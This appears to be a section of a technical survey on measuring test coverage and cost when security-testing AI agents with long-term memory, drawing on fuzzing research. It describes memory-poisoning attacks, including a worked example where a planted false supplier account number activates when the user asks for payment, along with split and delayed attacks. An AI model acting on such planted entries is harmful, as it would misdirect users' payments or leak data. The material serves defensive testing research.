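Protocol fuzzers count the distinct states a server has reached and the distinct transitions between them. On LightFTP, going from "password required" to "logged in" is one transition, however many messages produce it. AFLNet keeps a message sequence if it increases code or state coverage (*State Selection Algorithms and Their Impact on The Performance*, 2021). Fuzzers report counts rather than percentages because they discover states as they run and the total is unknown. The counts also depend on how a state is defined, as Natella showed with AFLNet's response codes, so a count can rise because of how states are labelled.

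Knowing more transitions can help a fuzzer reach new code. *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine* (2024) presents ProtocolGPT, which uses a language model to work out a server's states and transitions. Its developers turned the results into starting messages for AFLNet. Over five 24-hour runs, AFLNet covered 22% to 32% more code with these messages than with those from four other methods, which the developers attribute to the extra transitions. But AFLNet's developers found that rewarding new transitions during the search added almost nothing to code coverage. Both results can hold because good starting messages can help even if the later reward doesn't.

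ProtocolGPT's seeds worked less well on BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes. Some BGP transitions follow events such as routing updates, so client messages alone couldn't cover all the code. Similarly, system events trigger compaction in agents, so a tester who varies only the user's requests may never reach the memory states that compaction produces.

Most agents store memory as free text, so counting every possible memory state is impractical. Even ten fixed entries, each either present or absent, allow 1,024 states. Calculating the percentage of states tested requires a known total, so some researchers count smaller units instead.

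In *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025), Huang, Song and colleagues count pairs of API calls, which are requests that one piece of software makes to another. Their tool, StateGen, generates programs containing several calls, to test whether language models can write such code. Let o₁, o₂, …, o_N be the calls in a program, in order, and A the number of different calls available. Then

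adjacent transition coverage = |{(oᵢ, oᵢ₊₁) : 1 ≤ i < N}| / A²

One application tested with StateGen has five calls, which makes 25 possible ordered pairs of consecutive calls. A straight sequence of five calls covers at most four of these pairs, or 16%. Coverage grows as StateGen adds programs, and it grew faster with StateGen's guidance than without it. Programs that GPT-4.1 wrote unaided covered much less.

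Adjacent pairs of calls are easy to count but poorly suited to delayed attacks. Suppose an agent saves a note, converts some currency and then reads the note. The adjacent pairs are save–convert and convert–read, but the pair that matters for memory is save–read. StateGen's guidance instead pairs each call with the latest earlier call that changed the data it uses, so it would record save–read no matter how many unrelated calls came in between. Huang and colleagues didn't apply either measure to attacks.

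### Entries in a memory store

Other metrics count how much of the stored text the tests have retrieved. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, developed one for systems that search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model. These systems first cut the documents into passages called chunks. Let T be the set of test questions, C the set of all chunks, and R_k(q) the k chunks that the system retrieves for question q. Then

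chunk coverage = |⋃ R_k(q)| / |C|

where the union covers every q in T. In one of their examples, a financial system correctly answers a question about revenue after retrieving three chunks, two of them relevant. Its scores on that question are good. But if the collection has 100 chunks and every test retrieves the same three, chunk coverage is only 3%.

Meng, Tang and colleagues use the same ratio to evaluate U-Fuzz, but count memory entries instead of chunks. Their metric, Cov@B, is the share of entries that the system retrieves at least once within B valid test runs.

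U-Fuzz also tracks which changes it has tried. A mutation obligation is one combination of a seed, a type of change and the particular thing to change, such as deleting a given entry. Let Ω be the set of obligations available at the start of a round, and Ω_exec those for which U-Fuzz has run at least one valid mutant. Then

mutation coverage = |Ω_exec| / |Ω|

Retrieval novelty applies to a single test. It is 1 if the ranked list of retrieved entries hasn't appeared before in that round, and 0 if it has. The same entries in a different order count as novel.

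By these definitions, novelty alone determines which mutants U-Fuzz keeps, even though its rule also mentions coverage, because any list with a new entry is a new list. Coverage and divergence both affect which mutants get priority when the budget is short. Divergence measures how much rewording a question changes the ranking, giving more weight to changes near the top.

Entry coverage measures how much of one memory state the tests have read, while a protocol fuzzer's state coverage counts how many states the server has entered. If an agent rewrites its notes after every session, a tester can have full entry coverage of an old version of the memory without having tested the current one.

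### Two metrics on a ten-entry memory

Suppose an office assistant has these ten entries:

1. The user is vegetarian.
2. The hotel in Lyon is near the station.
3. Expenses go in euros.
4. The team dinner is on 4 May.
5. The user prefers morning trains.
6. The user's manager is Priya.
7. The supplier Norvik sends an invoice every month.
8. Norvik's account number (false, and planted by an attacker).
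9. The weekly report is due on Fridays.
10. The user's laptop is due for replacement.

The search returns three entries for each request. A tester runs five requests in this order:

| Request | Entries retrieved, in order | New entries | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can I eat on the trip? | 1, 4, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| When is the team dinner? | 4, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| What is due this week? | 9, 4, 7 | 2 | 1 |
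| Which suppliers do we use? | 7, 8, 6 | 2 | 1 |
| What date is the team dinner? | 4, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The tests retrieved entries 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so entry coverage is 7/10. The second request retrieved no new entries but produced a new ranking. The fifth produced nothing new but was worth running because it confirmed that rewording the question didn't change the search results.

To calculate mutation coverage, suppose the second request is the only seed, and the tester can reword it in one way, update entry 4, delete entry 4, or make an unrelated change to any of the other nine entries. That gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12 obligations. The fifth request fulfils the rewording obligation. If the tester also runs the update, the deletion and three of the unrelated changes, mutation coverage is 6/12, or 0.5. It could rise to 1 without the search ever returning entries 3, 5 or 10, because the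 tester can change an entry without the agent retrieving it.

### Whether higher coverage means more failures found

Meng, Tang and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with other searches, including one that kept and prioritised mutants only for reaching new memory entries. Each search had 8,000 test runs on LoCoMo, and the table gives averages over three repetitions.

| Memory system | Coverage-guided search: coverage | Coverage-guided search: failures | U-Fuzz: coverage | U-Fuzz: failures |
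|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.59 | 27.7 | 0.62 | 45.3 |
| A-MEM | 0.54 | 31.3 | 0.55 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 0.47 | 30.3 | 0.46 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 0.65 | 30.0 | 0.67 | 53.7 |

On A-MEM, U-Fuzz found more than twice as many failures as the coverage-guided search, with almost the same coverage. On Graphiti, it found twice as many with slightly less coverage. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviation across repetitions was at most four failures and the other benchmark, LongMemEval-S, showed the same pattern. On A-MEM, a search that used a language model to pick promising mutants also found more failures (35.7) than the coverage-guided search, although its coverage was only 0.38.

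Coverage was still related to the number of failures found. Random mutation reached fewer entries than the coverage-guided search on every system, and it found fewer failures. Across all seven search methods in the experiment, the rank correlation between coverage and failures is 0.71 on A-MEM and about 0.77 on Graphiti, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Seven methods is a small sample, and three of them are versions of U-Fuzz. But the figures suggest that coverage can distinguish a poor search from a reasonable one, though it is a poor predictor of which of two broad searches will find more failures.

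Meng, Tang and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing U-Fuzz's feedback signals one at a time. They conclude that coverage did most to widen the search, while novelty and divergence helped find more distinct behaviour among entries already reached. Removing types of mutation gave a similar result. Rewording questions and asking about missing facts affected coverage less than asking about other stored facts did, but they exposed kinds of failure that questions about other stored facts missed.

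Researchers have studied the relation between coverage and failures much more thoroughly in ordinary software. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each combination. As a campaign covered more branches, it also found more bugs, with an average correlation of 0.91. But the fuzzers' rankings by branch coverage and by bugs found agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.50. When two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one with higher coverage typically found fewer bugs on 10% to 20% of the programs.

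One possible reason they discuss, which also applies to agents, is that reaching the line of code that contains a bug is often not enough to trigger it, because the program may first have to run a certain sequence of statements. They recommend that researchers report both coverage and bugs.

*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Böhme also worked on, suggests that bug counts partly caused the disagreement. The study repeatedly split a set of test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. FuzzBench is the platform behind the 2022 data, and Magma is a collection of programs with known bugs.

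| Ranking on one half, compared with ranking on the other | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on half the programs predicted its bug ranking on the other half better than its bug count did. Bugs are rare, so a few lucky finds can change a fuzzer's rank, while coverage varies less from one set of programs to another. This is good evidence for using coverage to compare fuzzers for C and C++ programs, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the U-Fuzz results, where the gap in failures was in the same direction on four memory systems and two benchmarks.

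Kim and colleagues have more favourable evidence for retrieval systems. They ran the same questions in different orders and measured how early each order exposed distinct faults. Starting with questions that retrieved new chunks exposed faults earlier than a random order in 28 of 29 comparisons, with gains of 10% to 25% on their four financial datasets. Part of the advantage probably comes from how they counted faults. They treated two failures as the same fault if the system had retrieved nearly the same chunks both times, so an order that favours new chunks will tend to reach new faults sooner.

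### Why full coverage can miss a dormant attack

In the ten-entry example, the fourth request retrieved the attacker's account number. The assistant named Norvik as a supplier, which was correct and harmless. The attack would take effect only when the user asked the assistant to pay Norvik. The tester could bring coverage to 10/10 by adding questions about expenses, trains and the laptop, without ever asking the assistant to pay Norvik.

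This is because coverage takes the union of everything the tests retrieved, without recording which request retrieved each entry. Whether an attack works depends on both the entry and the request. The attacks that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, for instance, seldom succeeded when the later request was unrelated to the planted memory. An entry can also have no effect even when the request is suitable, as in many of the tests by Xie and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. One harmless retrieval is therefore weak evidence that an entry is safe, even if the tester chose the right request.

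The union also omits which entries the search returned together. This matters because a split attack does harm only when its parts appear in the same context. Ten entries form 45 pairs. The five requests in the example retrieved 70% of the entries but returned only nine of the pairs together, or 20%. At three entries per request, four requests could retrieve every entry, but retrieving every pair together would take at least 15.

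For agents such as HERMES, which load their stored memory at the start of each session, any single session gives complete entry coverage. Even a session about the weather would cover every entry, including a planted one. Entry coverage is informative only when a search selects some of the entries.

The count can also be too low if it covers only the search results rather than everything the system puts in the context. In the Memora run that Yang and colleagues used to illustrate indirect retrieval, such a count would leave the poisoned record marked as untested even though the agent had just read it.

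### Finding gaps and deciding when to stop

Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage. If no test has put an entry into the agent's context, the tester doesn't know from the tests how the agent would use it. In the example, the tester can see from the coverage that entries 3, 5 and 10 need attention, but couldn't learn this from an attack success rate of zero.

An algorithm by Kim and colleagues runs the existing questions, lists the chunks that none of them retrieved, and has a language model write new questions about those chunks. It repeats this until the budget runs out or coverage reaches a chosen target. It needs no oracle because it uses only the record of what the system retrieved. On average, choosing questions for new coverage reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times as fast as choosing them at random.

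Other measures of a test set's variety include entropy, which is higher when retrievals are spread evenly over the chunks. Entropy doesn't identify the untested chunks, and it can rise or fall when a tester adds questions, so there is no obvious point at which to stop. Coverage never falls as tests are added for a fixed collection, and its maximum is known.

But coverage may fall far short of that maximum. When Kim and colleagues ran every available question, coverage reached only 13% to 38%, depending on the dataset. With a target of 80%, the algorithm would have run until it used up its budget. A plateau also doesn't prove that the search is finished. On their medical dataset, coverage stopped growing after about 500 questions and began to rise again after about 1,600. Böhme and colleagues point out that a fuzzer may still find new bugs even when it can't cover any new branches.

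Testers can also use mutation coverage to decide when to stop. U-Fuzz can reach a coverage of 1 in a round by finishing every obligation, if each one yields a valid mutant and the budget allows. But the mutants it keeps become seeds for the next round and may create new obligations, so a coverage of 1 means only that the round is complete.

Kim and colleagues don't recommend aiming for 100% coverage, because some chunks contain boilerplate or lie outside the system's purpose. This advice is riskier in a security test, because an attacker has good reason to make a planted entry look unimportant, and a tester who skips such entries may miss the attack.

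Entry coverage also requires access to the retrieval results, which hosted products often hide. Meng, Tang and colleagues had to leave the coverage-guided search out of their experiment with hidden retrieval because its coverage can't be calculated without those results. U-Fuzz instead looked for new kinds of answer, which can guide a search but can't show how much of memory remains untested, because the number of possible kinds is unknown. Testers can still measure mutation coverage if they can confirm each change to memory through a log or a settings page.

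Where a product displays its saved memories, a tester may know how many entries there are but not which ones the system used. Sometimes the tester can infer this from the answer. An assistant that suggests a morning train has probably retrieved entry 5. If it names Norvik but doesn't mention an account number, the false entry may or may not have been in its context.

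## What it costs to explore long histories

A tester can raise coverage by running more tests, but a test of an agent with memory may need a long series of earlier sessions first. Each session adds time and model fees. The total depends on how many histories the tester tries, how much work it takes to reach each starting state, and how many times the tester repeats each test.

### Counting possible histories

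Suppose a user spends each session with an assistant on one of three tasks: reading email, filing expenses or booking travel. There are then 3 × 3 = 9 possible histories of two sessions. In general, if each of n sessions can be any of k kinds, there are kⁿ possible sequences.

| Sessions in the history (n) | 3 kinds of session | 10 kinds of session |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 100 |
| 4 | 81 | 10,000 |
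| 10 | 59,049 | 10 billion |

At one history per second, 10 billion histories would take about 317 years.

MemoryDojo has 97 different tasks and trajectories of up to 60 sessions. No task appears twice in a trajectory, so a 60-session trajectory has 97 × 96 × … × 38, or about 7 × 10¹⁰⁸, possible orders. The formula gives a higher count, 97⁶⁰ or about 10¹¹⁹, because it allows repeats. Some of the orders without repeats wouldn't run, since one task can make another impossible. The benchmark contains one 60-session task sequence. Even short histories are too numerous to try in full. Five of the 16 banking tasks can be chosen and ordered in 524,160 ways, and Yang and colleagues include ten banking trajectories of that length.

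A tester can find a common failure by trying a few session orders. When Das and colleagues shuffled 100 harmless sessions into 20 orders, one attack worked every time in 14 of them, so a handful of random orders would almost certainly have revealed it. An attack that needs one particular order is much harder to find by chance. If it needs five specific kinds of session in sequence, and there are ten equally likely kinds, a random five-session history has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching.

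Testing pairs takes much less work, because the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of tasks. When Yang and colleagues checked for conflicts between tasks in the same area of work, they had only 2,600 ordered pairs to try. But testing pairs can miss conflicts that arise only after several tasks, and testing pairs of sessions could similarly miss attacks that take several sessions.

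The 31 mixed trajectories in MemoryDojo contain 680 task sessions. Running them once for every combination of four attacker goals and five memory systems multiplies that to 13,600 sessions, all of which follow the same 31 task orders.

### Replaying a history or copying a checkpoint

Once a tester has chosen a history, each test needs the memory state that the history produces. As in U-Fuzz, the tester can get this state by copying a checkpoint or replaying the history, and one method can take far more resources than the other.

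If 4,000 tests all start from a memory built over 48 sessions, replaying the history for every test takes 192,000 sessions of setup, while building the memory once and copying it takes 48. If each test lasts one session, the totals are 196,000 and 4,048 sessions. Both inputs are realistic in size, since Meng, Tang and colleagues allowed 4,000 test runs on LongMemEval-S, and the histories that MemoryDojo takes from the same benchmark average about 48 sessions. But U-Fuzz used several checkpoints, so the calculation isn't an estimate of how many sessions that experiment took.

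Replaying a session can take less compute than running a new one. MemoryDojo feeds recorded conversations to the memory system, so the agent doesn't have to answer the old messages again. But the memory system still has to process each conversation, and it may use a model to extract facts or link entries.

Because of that processing, a replay also may not reproduce the original memory. Even if each session had a 99% chance of changing memory the same way as before, all 48 would do so only 62% of the time. Copying avoids this problem, which matters most in paired tests like U-Fuzz's, where a difference between two replays could be mistaken for an effect of the mutation.

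Checkpoints also help a tester who wants to try many related histories. Running the 81 four-session histories in the first example takes 324 sessions if each history starts from scratch. If the tester saves a checkpoint after every session and branches from it, it takes only 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120. Checkpoints save more sessions as histories get longer, but the number left to run still roughly triples with each added session.

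If the tester saves a checkpoint just after an attacker's text enters memory, every test run from it starts with the same stored entry. The tests then measure how the agent uses that entry, but not how often it would have stored something different, such as the warnings that some models saved in Leong's experiments. To measure the whole attack, the tester has to start from a copy of the memory made before the planting session, then rerun that session and everything after it.

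Experiments on delay therefore gain less from copying. Das and colleagues used 20 shuffled orders, which contain 2,000 harmless sessions in all. Random orders usually diverge within the first session or two, so they share almost no history that could be copied.

### Snapshots in ordinary software

Server fuzzing involves the same choice, though setup takes fractions of a second. AFLNet resends the opening messages for each test, and its user must write a clean-up script to undo changes to files and databases. *Nyx-Net* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021) instead runs the server in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire contents the fuzzer can save and restore. It takes its first snapshot just before the server receives any input. It can return a small program to that point about 12,000 times a second because it restores only the parts of memory that the test changed.

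Nyx-Net can also take a second snapshot partway through an input. In one example, it sends the first 100 packets of a 120-packet sequence, takes a snapshot, and then runs tens or hundreds of tests that change only the last 20 packets. On some slow programs, these second snapshots increased the number of tests per second more than tenfold. They were worthwhile even when the fuzzer used each one only 50 times.

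On a benchmark of 13 network services, Nyx-Net ran up to 300 times as many tests per second as AFLNet, partly because it replaced slow network connections with simulated ones. On about half the services, Nyx-Net covered more code in its first five minutes than AFLNet did in 24 hours.

A snapshot taken late in the input skips more repeated work, but an early one lets the fuzzer try different routes through the program. One of Nyx-Net's policies first places the snapshot at the end of the input, then moves it back one packet each time 50 tests find nothing new. For an agent, the equivalent would be to vary the last session first and then work backwards.

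Nyx-Net keeps only one extra snapshot at a time, because making a new one takes so little work that storing old ones would waste space. An agent's memory state, by contrast, can take dozens of sessions to rebuild, while a saved copy uses only disk space, so it makes sense to keep every useful checkpoint.

However, always returning to a clean state can hide a fault. In one of the 13 services, dcmtk, memory errors built up over AFLNet's tests until the program crashed. Nyx-Net cleared these errors after every test, so it found the crash reliably only with AddressSanitizer enabled. A tester who starts every agent test from the same checkpoint could similarly miss harm that accumulates across tests.

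### Why outsiders often have to replay

If an agent runs on the tester's own computer, the tester can put it in a virtual machine and copy its memory files, workspace and application data together. Copying only the memory database might miss something the agent left in a project file or a cache. The model can stay on a vendor's server as long as everything that carries over between sessions is in the copied files.

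With a hosted assistant, the memory is on the vendor's servers too. Testers may be able to see a list of saved facts, but they usually can't export the search index, the links between entries or any hidden summaries. Typing the facts into a new account doesn't reliably reproduce the original memory, because they go through the write step again and the system may reword or merge them. Testers therefore have to replay every session at the product's normal speed.

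The product may also change during a long campaign. Leong limits the results for commercial models to the versions available during the experiment, because later versions or different routing of requests could change them. A tester who replays the same messages a month later may therefore build a different memory. The vendor can copy its own database and keep an old model version running, so it could run the same campaign with far fewer sessions than an outsider.

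### How many repeats a test needs

Agents don't always respond the same way, so a tester also has to choose how many times to repeat each test. Suppose the attack's true success rate is p. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The table applies the formula to runs with no successes, and assumes four sessions per run.

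| Runs, all without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 40 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 160 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 400 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1,196 |

An agent that resists an attack ten times out of ten could therefore still fail about one time in four. Each row covers one attack on one agent with one history, and the bound applies only to the request the tester used. GPT-5.4's sudden leaks in Leong's follow-up experiment show how much a new request can change the result.

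Each repeat also has to be run for every combination of the other conditions in an experiment. Half of the 5,040 runs in Leong's comparison of defences had four sessions and half had one, for a total of about 12,600 sessions. Adding one more defence would add 1,800 sessions. The comparison tested only one attack, with its sessions in one fixed order.

Forty repeats are enough to recognise a defence that stops an attack completely, but too few to recognise one with a modest effect. Leong calculates that an experiment of this size has only a 21% chance of distinguishing a 10% success rate from zero. A 10% rate produces four successes in 40 runs on average. Leong used Fisher's exact test, which requires at least six successes in one group and none in the other to reach the usual 5% threshold, and more after correction for the number of comparisons.

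More repeats on the same machine may not help much. The models in this comparison ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output, and almost every combination leaked in either all 40 runs or none. Yet some models gave the opposite result after a restart or a software update. The 40 runs were therefore far from 40 independent observations of a model's general behavior, and the bounds in the table would be too low for them. Ten runs after each of four restarts would take about as many sessions and reveal more of this variation.

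Checkpoints are more valuable because tests need to be repeated. Asking the same question 40 times after a 48-session history takes 1,960 sessions if the tester replays the history each time, but only 88 if the tester runs it once and restores a checkpoint for each repeat.

### Why later failures cost more to find

A tester with more computing time will find more failures, but usually not in proportion. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this in ordinary software, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. They estimated the effect of adding machines by recalculating the recorded campaigns at higher speeds, assuming that twice as many machines would work twice as fast. Real machines would do somewhat worse because they would have to coordinate their work.

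"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" found that a fuzzer with twice the machines finds the same bugs in half the time. A search that took 5 hours and 40 minutes on one machine would finish in under a minute on 512. But to keep finding additional bugs in the same time, the tester has to keep multiplying the number of machines. In the paper's example, a company finds nothing more with 25,000 machines, then finds five new critical bugs in a month with 2.5 million. If the trend held, an attacker would need about 250 million machines to find another five.

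The explanation is that some bugs are much easier to trigger than others. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random test triggers bug i. The expected number of different bugs found in n tests is then

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where the sum covers all the bugs. Suppose a program has four bugs, with chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. On average, it takes 10 tests to trigger the first and 10,000 to trigger the last. Early testing finds the common bugs, and each one after that takes about ten times as many tests as the one before.

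The data come from fast programs, most of which ran more than 1,000 tests a second, so the exact trend may not hold for agents. The reasoning behind the formula also applies to random testing of agents if some failures are much rarer than others. Some failures from delayed attacks are probably very rare, because every stage from storage to activation has to succeed, and some attacks may also need a particular history.

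Progress can also resume after it seems to have stopped. Böhme and Falk noticed an unexpected rise in coverage on the program LibXML2 and continued its campaigns for three months. Coverage grew in two phases, so a tester who stopped during the first would have underestimated how much more coverage was possible.

The published U-Fuzz results give a rough idea of how many tests it takes to find a memory failure. This table shows the number of test runs divided by the average number of distinct failures the full version found.

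| Memory system | LoCoMo, 8,000 runs: failures | Runs per failure | LongMemEval-S, 4,000 runs: failures | Runs per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 45.3 | 177 | 40.3 | 99 |
| A-MEM | 73.3 | 109 | 66.3 | 60 |
| Graphiti | 62.0 | 129 | 53.0 | 75 |
| MemOS | 53.7 | 149 | 42.7 | 94 |

With half the budget, U-Fuzz found 80% to 90% as many failures. Diminishing returns could explain this, but so could the differences between the two benchmarks' histories and questions.

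The progress curves on LoCoMo are better evidence because they follow the same campaign as it grows. The full version kept finding failures for longer than the question-only one because it could switch to memory changes when new questions stopped producing results. A tester limited to a few hundred runs would do better to start with questions, while one with several thousand would miss many failures by leaving out memory changes.

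Counting runs understates the work that memory changes take, because it leaves out building each new memory state. Meng, Tang and colleagues also count only valid runs, so their budget leaves out the work that went into mutants they rejected.

### Published costs and falling prices

Meng, Tang and colleagues publish no token counts, prices or running times for U-Fuzz. A reader can't tell from the number of runs whether a campaign costs tens of dollars or thousands, because the price of a session depends on the model, the length of the conversation and how many calls the memory system makes.

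Leong reports a time limit of ten minutes per session, so the 12,600 sessions in the comparison of defences would take at most 2,100 hours if run one after another. The actual total was probably much lower, since only seven of the 5,040 runs contained a session that reached the limit.

If a session cost 10 cents, the 4,000 tests in the earlier illustration would cost $19,600 with replay and about $405 with copying. The ratio between the two totals would be the same at any price, provided that replayed and new sessions cost the same.

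*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model in the MemoryDojo experiments, could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

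The rate at which prices fall varies by task and over time. It was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases the 13-fold average on five benchmarks since 2023. Other methods give very different figures, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

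A 13-fold fall in price would make many existing experiments cheap to repeat, but it would barely extend an exhaustive search. With ten kinds of session, trying every four-session history from scratch takes 40,000 sessions and trying every five-session history takes 500,000, so a year of falling prices would lengthen the histories it could cover by only one session. In the example with four bugs, it would pay for finding about one more. Where the product allows it, copying instead of replaying would save as much in the 4,000-test illustration as a year and a half of price falls.

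Security testers may also benefit less than the average suggests. Roodman and Bye measure the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which can mean switching to a newer and smaller model. A tester checking whether a particular product is safe has to use that product's model, because an attack's success rate can differ greatly between models. If the product always runs on the latest and most expensive model, the price of a session may hardly fall. The tester can still use cheaper models to write test cases or judge results, if those models are accurate enough.

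However cheap the model is, somebody still has to review the judge's false alarms, and running time can also limit testing. A tester can run many histories at once, but the sessions within each history have to run in order, because each one depends on the memory that the previous one left. At two minutes a session, a 48-session history takes more than an hour and a half to replay.
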